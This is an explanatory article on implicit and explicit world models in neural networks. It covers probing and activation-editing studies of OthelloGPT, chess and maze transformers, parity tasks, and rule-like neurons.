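# Implicit and explicit world models in neural networks

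## What counts as a world model, and what makes one explicit

A world model is a representation of the state of a domain, such as a board game or a city, that a system uses to predict or to act. The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the positions of the pieces on the board or the location of a taxi in the city. In stronger senses of the term, a world model also includes the rule that gives the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers have long built such models into robots and game-playing programs. Much recent research is about whether a neural network can develop a world model that nobody designed, just from being trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

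The idea of an inner model predates neural networks. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people and animals carry a "small-scale model" of the world and of their own possible actions, which lets them test several courses of action before choosing one. One of his examples of a model was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the tide does, and for Craik this similarity of "relation-structure" was enough to make it a model. He added that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

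### Surface statistics or internal models

Researchers disagree about whether language models contain world models. Sceptics base their case on the training data. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training text without reference to meaning. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) says more precisely that a language model models the distribution of word forms in text, and that "corpus model" would be a better name for it. The slides' working definition of meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, and text supplies only the form.

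The other side's vocabulary comes largely from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from move lists alone. The paper uses "surface statistics" to mean a long list of correlations with no causal model of the process behind the sequence, and "world model" to mean an understandable model of that process. It suggests that sequence prediction can produce a world model.

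*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) sets out a linguist's version of the sceptical argument. On this argument, language is a generative system that works on structural representations, and linguists have held since Chomsky's work of 1957 that surface statistics cannot characterise such a system. Language models are statistical models trained on surface strings, so they do not model language. The paper argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because training a network on strings doesn't settle what it computes from them. Neural sequence models can in principle implement generative systems far removed from string statistics, and whether a particular trained network does so is a question for experiment.

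### A lamp and a list of presses

A lamp with one button can illustrate such an experiment. Each press turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. The lamp starts off. Someone keeps a log with one symbol per second, 1 for a press and 0 for no press, and occasionally looks at the lamp and adds the word "on" or "off" to the log.

Next-token prediction on these logs works as follows. The network takes in the symbols so far and computes a probability for every symbol that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the symbol that did come next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the separate predictions, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes in its standard form:

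p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

A network that learns from the logs has no access to the lamp itself. To predict "on" and "off" well, it needs one fact that the log contains only indirectly, which is whether the number of presses so far is odd. This fact is the state, because the times of the presses and their exact number don't affect what the lamp does next. If s is the state (1 for on) and a is the latest symbol, the transition is sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ (mod 2).

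If the network tracks the lamp, it does so in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position in the sequence has its own list of activations, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds to it.

Researchers first test whether the activations encode the state at all, using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one chosen fact from activations. They run the network on a few thousand logs, save the activations h at some layer, label each with the true state of the lamp, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the lamp is on. Then they test the probe on new logs. High accuracy means that the lamp's state can be read from the activations.

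A probe may decode a state from a network's activations even if the network does not use that state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, make this distinction by using probing to find what information is present and activation patching to find which information matters for the prediction. Patching is one kind of intervention, which means editing activations to see whether the output changes as it should. For the lamp, one could take two logs that differ only in their first symbol, run the network on the second, and copy in activations from its run on the first. If the prediction changes to the first log's answer, the copied activations carried something the network relies on. An encoded state is deployable if it affects the response, and inert if a probe can decode it but the network does not use it.

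The same paper found that language models can track a changing state without updating it step by step. Their task was to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. The lamp is the smallest case, with two objects and either a swap or no swap each second. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements into blocks that doubled in length from layer to layer, so eight seconds of button presses would take three rounds. Some models used a second method, which began with a shortcut that ruled out half the answers and was sometimes markedly worse on long sequences.

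The remaining question is whether the encoded state stays correct when the inputs change. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies the streaming parity task, which is in effect the lamp example. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network on every list of up to ten symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single vector of activations, which here had 100 units. At intervals during training, they drew a diagram of the network with a node for each distinct activation vector and arrows showing which vector each symbol leads to next.

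Early in training, the diagram grew into a complete tree with a separate node for every possible list. At that stage the network was right on all its training data but wrong on longer lists. Once the training error had fallen to zero, the nodes began to merge, and when the diagram had become finite, the network was right on lists of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on every later output, whatever symbols followed. This is like no longer distinguishing histories that leave the lamp in the same condition. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that vectors merge because the quickest way to correct one is often to move it towards a neighbour that already gives the right output, and that merging requires enough data and small initial weights.

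So training can produce a sound state, but isn't guaranteed to. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) gave the same problem to small four-layer transformers. With inputs of only eight symbols and 65,536 training examples, the five runs got between 49.7% and 59.1% of their own training examples right, when guessing would get about half. The paper attributes this more to learning than to any limit on what a transformer can compute. Changing any single symbol reverses the answer, and functions that sensitive are hard to learn.

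Superposition also complicates both probes and interventions. A network with more facts to store than its activations have dimensions can store them as overlapping directions. For example, it could represent three lamps in two dimensions by giving each lamp an arrow of length one, with the arrows 120 degrees apart, and adding up the arrows of the lit lamps. With one lamp lit, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, which a probe can separate easily. With all three lit, the arrows cancel, and the activations are the same as with none lit. The scheme works when few lamps are on at once. However, an edit meant for one lamp also shifts the readings for the other two, and an encoding that a probe can read easily on ordinary inputs can fail on an unusual combination.

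### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a four-part definition of a world model based on the practice of probing. They did so partly because they had seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

1. A world W, which can be anything at all. Here it is the room with the lamp, the button and the person.
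2. An observation function α that turns the world into input data X. Here α is the keeping of the log.
3. A network f from inputs X to outputs Y, cut in two at some layer. The first part, f₁, takes the input to the activations Z at the cut, and the second part, f₂, takes the activations to the output.
4. A model M with two routes into it. One, φ₁, goes straight from the world (look at the lamp and write down 1 or 0). The other, g, goes from the activations.

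The activations contain the world model M if the two routes agree, meaning φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. Looking at the lamp must give the same answer as keeping the log, running it through the first part of the network and reading off the result. In practice the match is approximate. Li and colleagues accept that an imperfect match may mean the network mixes a world model with heuristics, which are local rules that give the right answer in some cases without using the full state.

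Both φ₁ and g have to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, usually linear functions in the case of g. Without this restriction almost anything would pass, because even if the activations were just a copy of the log, a complex enough g could count the presses itself.

Three further conditions rule out cases that are trivial even with simple functions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have read it from the raw input. The total number of presses fails this condition because it is the sum of the log. Whether the total is odd meets the condition, because over two seconds the logs 01 and 10 leave the lamp on while 00 and 11 leave it off, and no straight line separates those pairs. If a linear probe succeeds on the activations, f₁ must therefore have done part of the computation. The condition also matters outside toy cases. Counts of which words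 occur together already contain a rough linear model of many facts, including geography, and Li and colleagues think it is still open whether the linear maps of places found in language models count as learned.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could recover it from the output. The term does not refer to sudden appearance during training. A network whose only task is to output whether a lamp is "on" or "off" has no emergent model of the lamp, because the output already gives the lamp's state. By this standard, van Rossem and Saxe's network has no emergent model, however well it works. Suppose instead that the room has two lamps and the log records only how many are lit. The answer "one" doesn't determine which lamp is lit, so a representation of the left-hand lamp would be emergent.

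The *causal* condition concerns f₂. In its complete form, M alone determines the output, meaning there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. Li and colleagues expect this only in synthetic tasks. The weaker form requires M to determine some aspect of the output that varies. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, so the neuron determined the sentiment of the text, though not the next character. In a transformer, such an edit may need to cover several layers, because different layers can read and write the same model in the residual stream.

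Accuracy is not one of these conditions. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each move sequence in a table, and Li and colleagues would not say that it has a model of the game. A table goes straight from input to output, with no intermediate stage from which a simple map recovers the board. The row number doesn't count as such a stage, because row numbers are arbitrary labels and a map from them to boards would have to be as long as the table. Li and colleagues use a check from earlier work on probing, in which they replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe does just as well. On a table it would, since shuffling the rows makes no difference to the probe.

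A lookup table also has no output for a sequence it doesn't contain. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses this to argue that OthelloGPT cannot be a lookup table, because it still made legal moves in games from a quarter of the game tree that was missing from its training data. Van Rossem and Saxe's network was close to a lookup table in its tree-shaped phase, and it failed on sequences it had not seen, as a table would.

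The definition deliberately covers states and leaves out the effects of actions. A network could satisfy every condition for the lamp and still have no rule for what a press does that it could apply to a hypothetical lamp. Other definitions require more. *Beyond World Models* (2025) includes the rules by which states change and calls this the prevailing conception. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a model of hidden state, of how observations arise from it, and of how actions change it. This is closer to Craik's small-scale model, which included the organism's own possible actions. Stronger definitions still need conditions that exclude trivial cases. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model satisfies a textbook definition with states, actions and transitions if the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next word, and the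 transition appends that word. Such a world model is not learned in Li and colleagues' sense, because the input is already the state.

A network can also have an accurate world model, and use it, without being able to build another. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems with the same map of six places and the same route-finding procedure. They give the same answer to every possible question about that map, so testing them on it cannot tell them apart. But when both are given reports on the fifteen possible connections in a new environment, one builds a new map and the other keeps its old one. Similarly, a network that tracks the lamp perfectly may be unable to use logs from a lamp that needs two presses to build a model of that lamp.

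### Two meanings of "explicit"

The lamp's state can also be stored outside the activations, in a program or in written text, and people then call the world model explicit. The word can refer to either of two properties, and a model can have one without the other. The first is being a separate component that engineers built in and can remove or replace. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a planner that queries a world model about what would happen, with either part replaceable while the other stays. If the system acts badly, this separation lets its builders find out whether the prediction or the choice of action was wrong. The second property is being inspectable, which means that a person or a program can read the model without first training a decoder.

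| | Needs a decoder | Readable as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| No component of its own | OthelloGPT | A chain of thought |
| A component of its own | A learned latent simulator, such as MuZero's | A program |

OthelloGPT has neither property. Nobody set aside a place in it for the board, and the board came to light only through probes.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a learned component dedicated to predicting what follows from a move, and a search procedure that uses those predictions. The component represents states as vectors of numbers and learns to predict only what planning needs, so there is no picture of the board to inspect. The boundary between implicit and explicit world models isn't perfectly sharp. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that Ha and Schmidhuber's earlier design includes a decoder that can turn imagined states back into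 images.

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. For the lamp, it might be "press, on; pause, on; press, off". Anyone can read the state at each step, but the same network writes and reads the steps, and there is no separate part to remove. *Speech World Model* (2025) treats such a text as a simulated path through a space of states. Writing out the steps helps with the problem that the small transformers failed to solve. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks at lengths up to 128, and they don't list parity among the exceptions.

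Training can also move a state from written text, where anyone can read it, into the activations, where only a decoder can recover it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an experiment on the parity of 16 bits out of 30. A four-layer transformer first learned with all the intermediate results written out. Each later stage of training blanked half of the remaining results, and the error jumped and then fell back. By the end, the network gave the answer from the bits alone, with 100% accuracy on validation data, and each layer was combining the intermediate results in pairs. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. Its design makes the task much easier by including a function equal to 0 on even whole numbers and 1 on odd ones, but the network still has to learn which bits to add up.

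A program has both properties. One variable stores whether the lamp is on, and one line flips it at each press. A person can check that line without running any network, and it works as well for a million presses as for ten.

Surveys from 2026 often draw the line elsewhere. Oh calls a world model explicit if it has a transition model that can be queried to simulate future states step by step, and implicit if it has no such standalone model and its predictive structure is embedded only in its representations or choice of actions. MuZero's model is explicit by this definition. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls it implicit, apparently because it predicts only what planning needs and contains no stated rules of the game. Zhu applies "implicit world models" to language models as a class. Much of the contradiction over MuZero goes away if being a separate component and being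 readable are treated as different properties, since MuZero's model has the first but not the second. In research on activations, a world model is implicit if it arises through training without anyone having designed a component for it, so OthelloGPT's board is implicit and MuZero's simulator is explicit but not readable.

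## Reading and editing the board inside game-playing networks

Othello is a harder version of the lamp example. The network again gets only a log of what people did, but the board has 64 squares, and a single move can change many of them. *Emergent World Representations* introduced the test that much of the later work on game-playing networks has followed. Researchers decode the board from the network's activations, then edit the activations to represent a different board and check whether the predicted moves change to match.

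### How one move changes many squares

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of eight rows (A to H, from the top) and eight columns (1 to 8). The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. A move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, with no gaps, along a row, column or diagonal. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A player with no legal move passes.

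If black opens at C5, the new disc and the black disc on E5 trap the white disc on D5, which turns black. White can now reply only at C4, C6 or E6. Later in the game, a single move can turn six discs in one row and more along other lines. A disc can also turn many times, so knowing who played on C5 is not enough to know the disc's present colour. That depends on whether a later move trapped it, which depended on the colours of other discs at the time, and so on back to the start of the game.

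### Decoding the board

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 512 activations at each position. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Each square is initially an arbitrary vector, so the network starts with no information that C5 is next to D5. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on part of a collection of about 140,000 games between people. In games it had not seen, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after training on human games, and 93.29% before any training. The rate was 0.02% for the version trained without a quarter of the game tree.

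The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others had a hidden layer that let them combine features before scoring. On the network trained on random games, the best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7%.

On an untrained network, whose random weights still preserve some information about the moves, the best linear probe had an error rate of 26.7% and the best nonlinear probe 25.4%. The nonlinear probe's hidden layer was almost no help on its own in working out the board from scrambled moves, so the fall in that probe's error rate to 1.7% on the trained network must reflect something that training put into the activations. Training the network lowered the linear probe's error rate by only about six percentage points. *Emergent World Representations* concluded that the network encoded the board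 in a form that was nonlinear "in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code for the board in the same network by changing the probe's labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty classified 90.9% of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. With black, white and empty as the labels, accuracy never exceeded 75.0%.

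A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For a given disc, let m be 1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

c = m · t

Suppose the network encodes m along some direction in its activations. A high value along that direction then means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe trained on both kinds of turn can still separate occupied squares from empty ones, but it learns little about colour. Adding t as a second direction doesn't help, because colour depends on the product of m and t, which no weighted sum of the two can give. The lamp's odd and even presses posed the same problem. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The nonlinear probes of the first study were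 therefore probably computing colour themselves, by combining two facts that the network encoded linearly.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural variables for this network. It predicts the moves of both players, and the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. With relative labels, the network can therefore use the same weights for black and white.

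When a linear probe fails to read one variable, a closely related variable may still be easy to read. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and use an example from physics to show that the problem isn't limited to Othello. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. Someone looking for distance would call that a nonlinear code, but it is a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

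### How much of the board a probe gets for nothing

An accuracy of 99% still needs a standard of comparison. Anyone with the move list can tell which squares are empty, and can guess the colour of many discs from who placed them, without turning a single disc over. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how far a probe gets beyond guesses of this kind. The *floor* is the best accuracy that a classifier achieves from a deliberately limited description of the input. The *ceiling* is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the gap between the two is the *headroom*. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

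U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 1 means that the probe recovers from the activations everything that could be recovered from the input, and 0 means that it does no better than the limited description.

Garg set three baselines for OthelloGPT by having a classifier predict the state of each square from a limited description of the game, with each description adding to the last. Using only the move number and the square's position, the classifier labeled 62% of squares correctly. Adding facts about the last few moves raised this to 66%. The strongest baseline also used whether anyone had played on the square, which player it was, and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped. It reached 81% accuracy for the labels mine, yours and empty. This figure is so high because 46% of the squares were empty, which the move list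 shows directly, and the classifier also got about 65% of the occupied squares right (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.65 ≈ 0.81).

The ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. The linear probe for mine and yours had an accuracy of 0.986, which Garg rounds to 0.99. So

U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.176 / 0.19 ≈ 0.93

or 92% with the paper's unrounded figures. Nearly all of what this probe reads beyond the easy part is the effect of discs turning over, which is the part of the state that takes real work to compute.

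| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Strictest floor | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white was about 75% accurate, below the floor set by a classifier that never flips a disc. The nonlinear probe gained 45% of the headroom between its floor and perfect accuracy. This result is less damaging to the original study than it looks, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square and treats the results as lower bounds. The original study's nonlinear probe was right about 98.3% of squares, which would be roughly 91% of the headroom above the same floor.

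The measure depends on what the limited description leaves out. A classifier that estimated flips by a rule of thumb would raise the floor, so every probe would recover less. As Garg points out, the measure also does not test whether the network uses what the probe reads.

### Comparing networks with one another

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, had other doubts about probes. A probe can pick up accidental correlations, and 64 separate classifiers don't show how the network arranges the squares relative to one another. They instead compared networks directly, training seven language models on Othello (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5), some from random weights and some from weights already trained on text. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier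 training on text gave no consistent advantage and often made the results worse.

To compare two models, Yuan and Søgaard ran both on the same games, took the activations from the last layer of each, and looked for a matrix W that brings one set as close as possible to the other. One version of the procedure used pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. The other had no such pairs and first adjusted W until a separate network could no longer distinguish the two sets. On random games, the average cosine similarity after alignment was between 0.74 and 0.93 with pairs and between 0.73 and 0.97 without. A value of 1 means that matched activations point in exactly the same direction.

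Yuan and Søgaard regard this similarity as the most solid evidence so far that language models learn the Othello board. It does show that quite different designs arrive at related activations, but it seems to be weaker evidence for a learned board than the probes, because the activations are never compared with the board itself. Two networks could agree because both encode the move number and which squares are occupied. The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training still chose an illegal move more than a quarter of the time, so whatever they shared was not a reliable representation of the board. The paper's maps of individual predictions are consistent with a spatial code, since the vector most similar to the predicted move's belonged to a neighbouring square.

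### Editing a square

None of these measurements settles whether the board represented in the network affects its output, but editing the activations can. For example, after a game that consists only of black's move at C5, white's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6. An experimenter can keep the move list the same and change the activations so that D5 reads as white instead of black, which the network encodes as a change from "yours" to "mine".

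On the edited board, white can no longer play C6, because the disc that move would have trapped is now white. C4 and E6 remain legal. B5, D3 and F5 become legal, because each would trap one black disc against the white disc on D5. If the network uses the encoded board, its predictions should change from {C4, C6, E6} to {B5, C4, D3, E6, F5}. No real game can reach this board, because black's move to C5 must have flipped at least one white disc.

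Nanda and colleagues make such an edit with a single addition:

x′ = x + α · d

Here x is the residual stream, d is the probe's direction for "D5 is mine", and α sets how much of d is added. To remove a disc, they add the direction for "empty" instead. The first study had no linear directions to add, so it kept the nonlinear probe fixed and used gradient descent on the activations to reduce the probe's error against the edited board.

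With either method, editing one layer is often not enough, because later layers can restore the old board from information the edit did not change. *Emergent World Representations* describes a case where researchers flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but the probe found the original colour again at the sixth. The change held only after they repeated it in later layers. Editing the fourth layer and every layer after it worked best. Earlier layers do not yet contain a reliable board, and if the edits start too late, too few layers remain to compute new moves from the edited board.

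To score an edit, the researchers count the legal moves on the edited board, take that many of the network's most probable moves, and compare the two sets. In the example, they would take five moves. If C6 is still among them, a legal move must be missing, and the case counts as two errors, one for the wrong move and one for the missing one.

The first study ran this test on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. After the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. When the researchers scored its original predictions against the edited boards, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. Since errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of cases contained any mistake. Vector addition worked as well, averaging 0.10 errors for changing a disc's colour and 0.02 for removing a disc.

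This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance would be, because almost any large disturbance of the activations will spoil a network's predictions. Here the predictions changed to a different, correct set of moves, which someone could work out in advance from the rules of Othello. That would be hard to explain if the probe had found a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use.

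Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. The researchers changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect when the players are trying to win. However, an edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the square. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line, so a move that traps discs along two lines stays legal when an edit breaks one of them.

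### Boards that a probe can read but the network doesn't use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found inert boards like these by training much smaller networks. The smallest had one layer and one attention head, and about 95% of its predicted moves were legal. A linear probe could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of a full-sized one, where the accuracy was 90.8%. They then edited the activations from one game to encode the board of another that differed in the latest move. This brought the predictions closer to those for the other game in a network with four layers and one head, much as in the full-sized network, but not in the one-layer networks.

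The 90.8% result is only about halfway between Garg's floor of 81% and 100%, so the one-layer networks had at best a partial representation of the board, and they didn't use it.

The full-sized network is a clearer example. Probes on its last two layers classified about 99.5% of squares correctly, yet editing either layer alone had no effect on the predicted moves, while editing the middle layers did. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board in the middle layers and uses it there. After the last layer, only a linear map to the possible moves remains. No linear map can apply the rule for legal moves to a board, so editing the board at that point is too late to change the predictions. Whether the same state is deployable can therefore depend on the layer.

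### Chess

The Othello results were weaker for the network trained on human games, where the best nonlinear probe was wrong about 9.4% of squares. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, attributed this to the small number of games rather than to a need for artificial data that covers the whole game evenly. Karvonen trained chess networks on 16 million human games, 120 times as many as in the Othello collection. The networks read and predicted the games one character at a time. In the larger network, a linear probe correctly identified the contents of each square (one of twelve kinds of piece, or nothing) 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% in an untrained network.

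For the edits, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, and sampled five new moves from the network. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low without the edit mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece.

That figure is ambiguous on its own, because a network that merely stopped moving the piece would also score well. But on the real board, where the piece still stood, the share of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, because the network now moved other pieces on to occupied squares. It might, for instance, move a queen to the square of the deleted pawn. The edit therefore made the rest of the network compute moves as if the square were empty. When Karvonen deleted one pawn, the probe also read the other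 pawns less distinctly, which is the sort of side effect that superposition would produce.

Human chess games, unlike random Othello games, reflect the strength of the players, and the chess networks encode this strength as well as the board. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network. Adding a direction for high skill to the activations improved the network's play, most in games that began with 20 random moves, where the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%.

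### Other routes to a legal move

A successful edit shows that the network's representation of the board affects its prediction, but the prediction may also have other causes. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in the second half of Othello games. For each position, they identified the first layer at which the probe read the whole board correctly and the first layer at which the network's output map gave the right set of legal moves. If the network always worked out the moves from the board, the board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves were often readable before the board was, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

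The test might have been too strict, since a network might not need all 64 squares. But the pattern remained when the test required only 90% of the board, and when it required only the squares that made the legal moves possible. One explanation is that late in a game few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a local rule about a square and its surroundings can often work without the full board. The next section covers how the network computes such rules.

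The network still makes some use of the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after the thirtieth move, the network averaged 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Hazineh and colleagues, by contrast, found that their edits worked mainly early in the game, and suggested that the network may fall back on surface statistics as the game tree narrows. The results may differ because Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues changed several. Both results would also fit a network with two parallel routes to its predictions, one that uses the board and one that doesn't. The probe also becomes less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network neglects the board because it has an easier route, or developed the other route because it has trouble computing the board.

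### Unusual positions

The edits to unreachable boards test only one of the network's two steps in situations far from training. In terms of the earlier definition, f₁ turns the moves into a board and f₂ turns the board into predictions. An edit replaces part of the output of f₁, so success on an impossible board is evidence about f₂. The move list in these experiments was always an ordinary game, so they can't show whether f₁ would compute the right board from an unusual move list.

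Reading and editing can give different results in networks trained on mazes. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out the shortest path through small mazes. The input was a shuffled list of the connections between neighbouring cells, followed by a start and a target. To find where the networks stored these connections, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This method doesn't require researchers to choose the variables beforehand. They then used labelled examples to match features to connections.

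Spies and colleagues found that one of their maze-solving networks used a single feature for each connection in the maze. Another used two, a general feature that appeared with every connection and one specific to that connection. They think this may explain why earlier attempts to edit mazes with linear probes failed, because a single probe direction would have disturbed the general feature too. When they switched on the feature for a missing connection, the networks often planned a path as if the connection existed. Switching a feature off to remove a connection worked less well.

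The network with two features per connection had learned a separate code for each position in its input. It failed on mazes with more connections than it had seen in training because their lists were longer. But when Spies and colleagues gave it a list of familiar length and added one more connection by editing its activations, it took account of that connection in 35% of cases. So its later layers could sometimes plan through a maze that its earlier layers could not have read from a list.

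## How the network computes the board: rules and heuristics

OthelloGPT can't work out the board as a person would, by setting up the four starting discs and replaying the game, turning discs over after each move. A game has up to 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers. It can't easily build on its earlier results either. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a layer can use only what the network had computed at earlier positions in the sequence by the same depth. If the board after move 20 is complete only in the sixth layer, the early layers can't use it when they process move 21.

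Probes and edits show that the network computes a representation of the board. To find out how, researchers have examined its individual neurons. In each transformer layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then neurons (2,048 per layer in OthelloGPT) process the current position alone. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. The neurons' computations look more like a large collection of local rules than a replay of the game.

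### A rule for one column

In 2024, a group of researchers who were reverse-engineering OthelloGPT concluded that it probably computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a few squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, who extended that work, cite one of these rules as an example. It belongs to a single neuron in the second layer:

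*If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

"Yours" here refers to the player who has just played A4. If white plays A4 when the column below it has black discs on B4 and C4 and a white disc on D4, the move traps the two black discs and turns them white. Black moves next, so all three discs below A4 are now "yours", and the rule is correct here. The rule doesn't need to check whether D4 is occupied, because D4 holds a disc from the start of the game.

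Suppose that every disc in the column below A4 is black, and that white's move was legal because it trapped a disc in row A. No disc in the column flips, so B4, C4 and D4 should all be labelled "mine". The neuron fires anyway, because it responds only to which squares are occupied, and it shifts the network's representation of all three squares towards the wrong colour. The network then takes more layers to reach the right colours, because other rules have to outweigh the error. A probe's reading for a square often rises and falls several times in the first five layers before it settles.

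A first-layer neuron enforces the condition on B4 by suppressing this neuron if B4 has not yet appeared in the move list. The rule applies only to this column. Othello treats the same arrangement one column to the right in the same way, but the network needs other neurons to handle it.

Neurons in the later layers detect the patterns that make a move legal. For example, C1 is a legal move if it is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine", because the new disc would trap the one on D2 along a diagonal. Each playable square has 15 to 18 such patterns, which differ in direction and in the number of trapped discs. In the 2024 analysis, some neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers detected about three quarters of all the patterns almost perfectly, and each of these neurons was specific to one move.

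### Finding the rules automatically

Singh and colleagues replaced this neuron-by-neuron search with a program that fits a decision tree to every neuron. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Here the number is the neuron's activation, and the questions can be about the content of any square, the latest move, or whether that move turned over a particular disc. A tree for the C1 neuron might predict a high activation only if D2 is "yours", E3 is "mine" and C1 is empty. The researchers fitted the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions in a row. They then collected the sequences of answers that lead to high activations, which gives each neuron a description of the form "this and this, or that and that".

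They scored each tree by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for. In the sixth layer, 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%, had a tree that scored above 0.7. Some of the other neurons may follow rules that the trees couldn't express. A pattern that traps three discs has five conditions (an empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's), which is more than a tree can check with four questions. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't work by rules of this kind.

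A neuron could be described well even if the network didn't need it. In one test, the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers.

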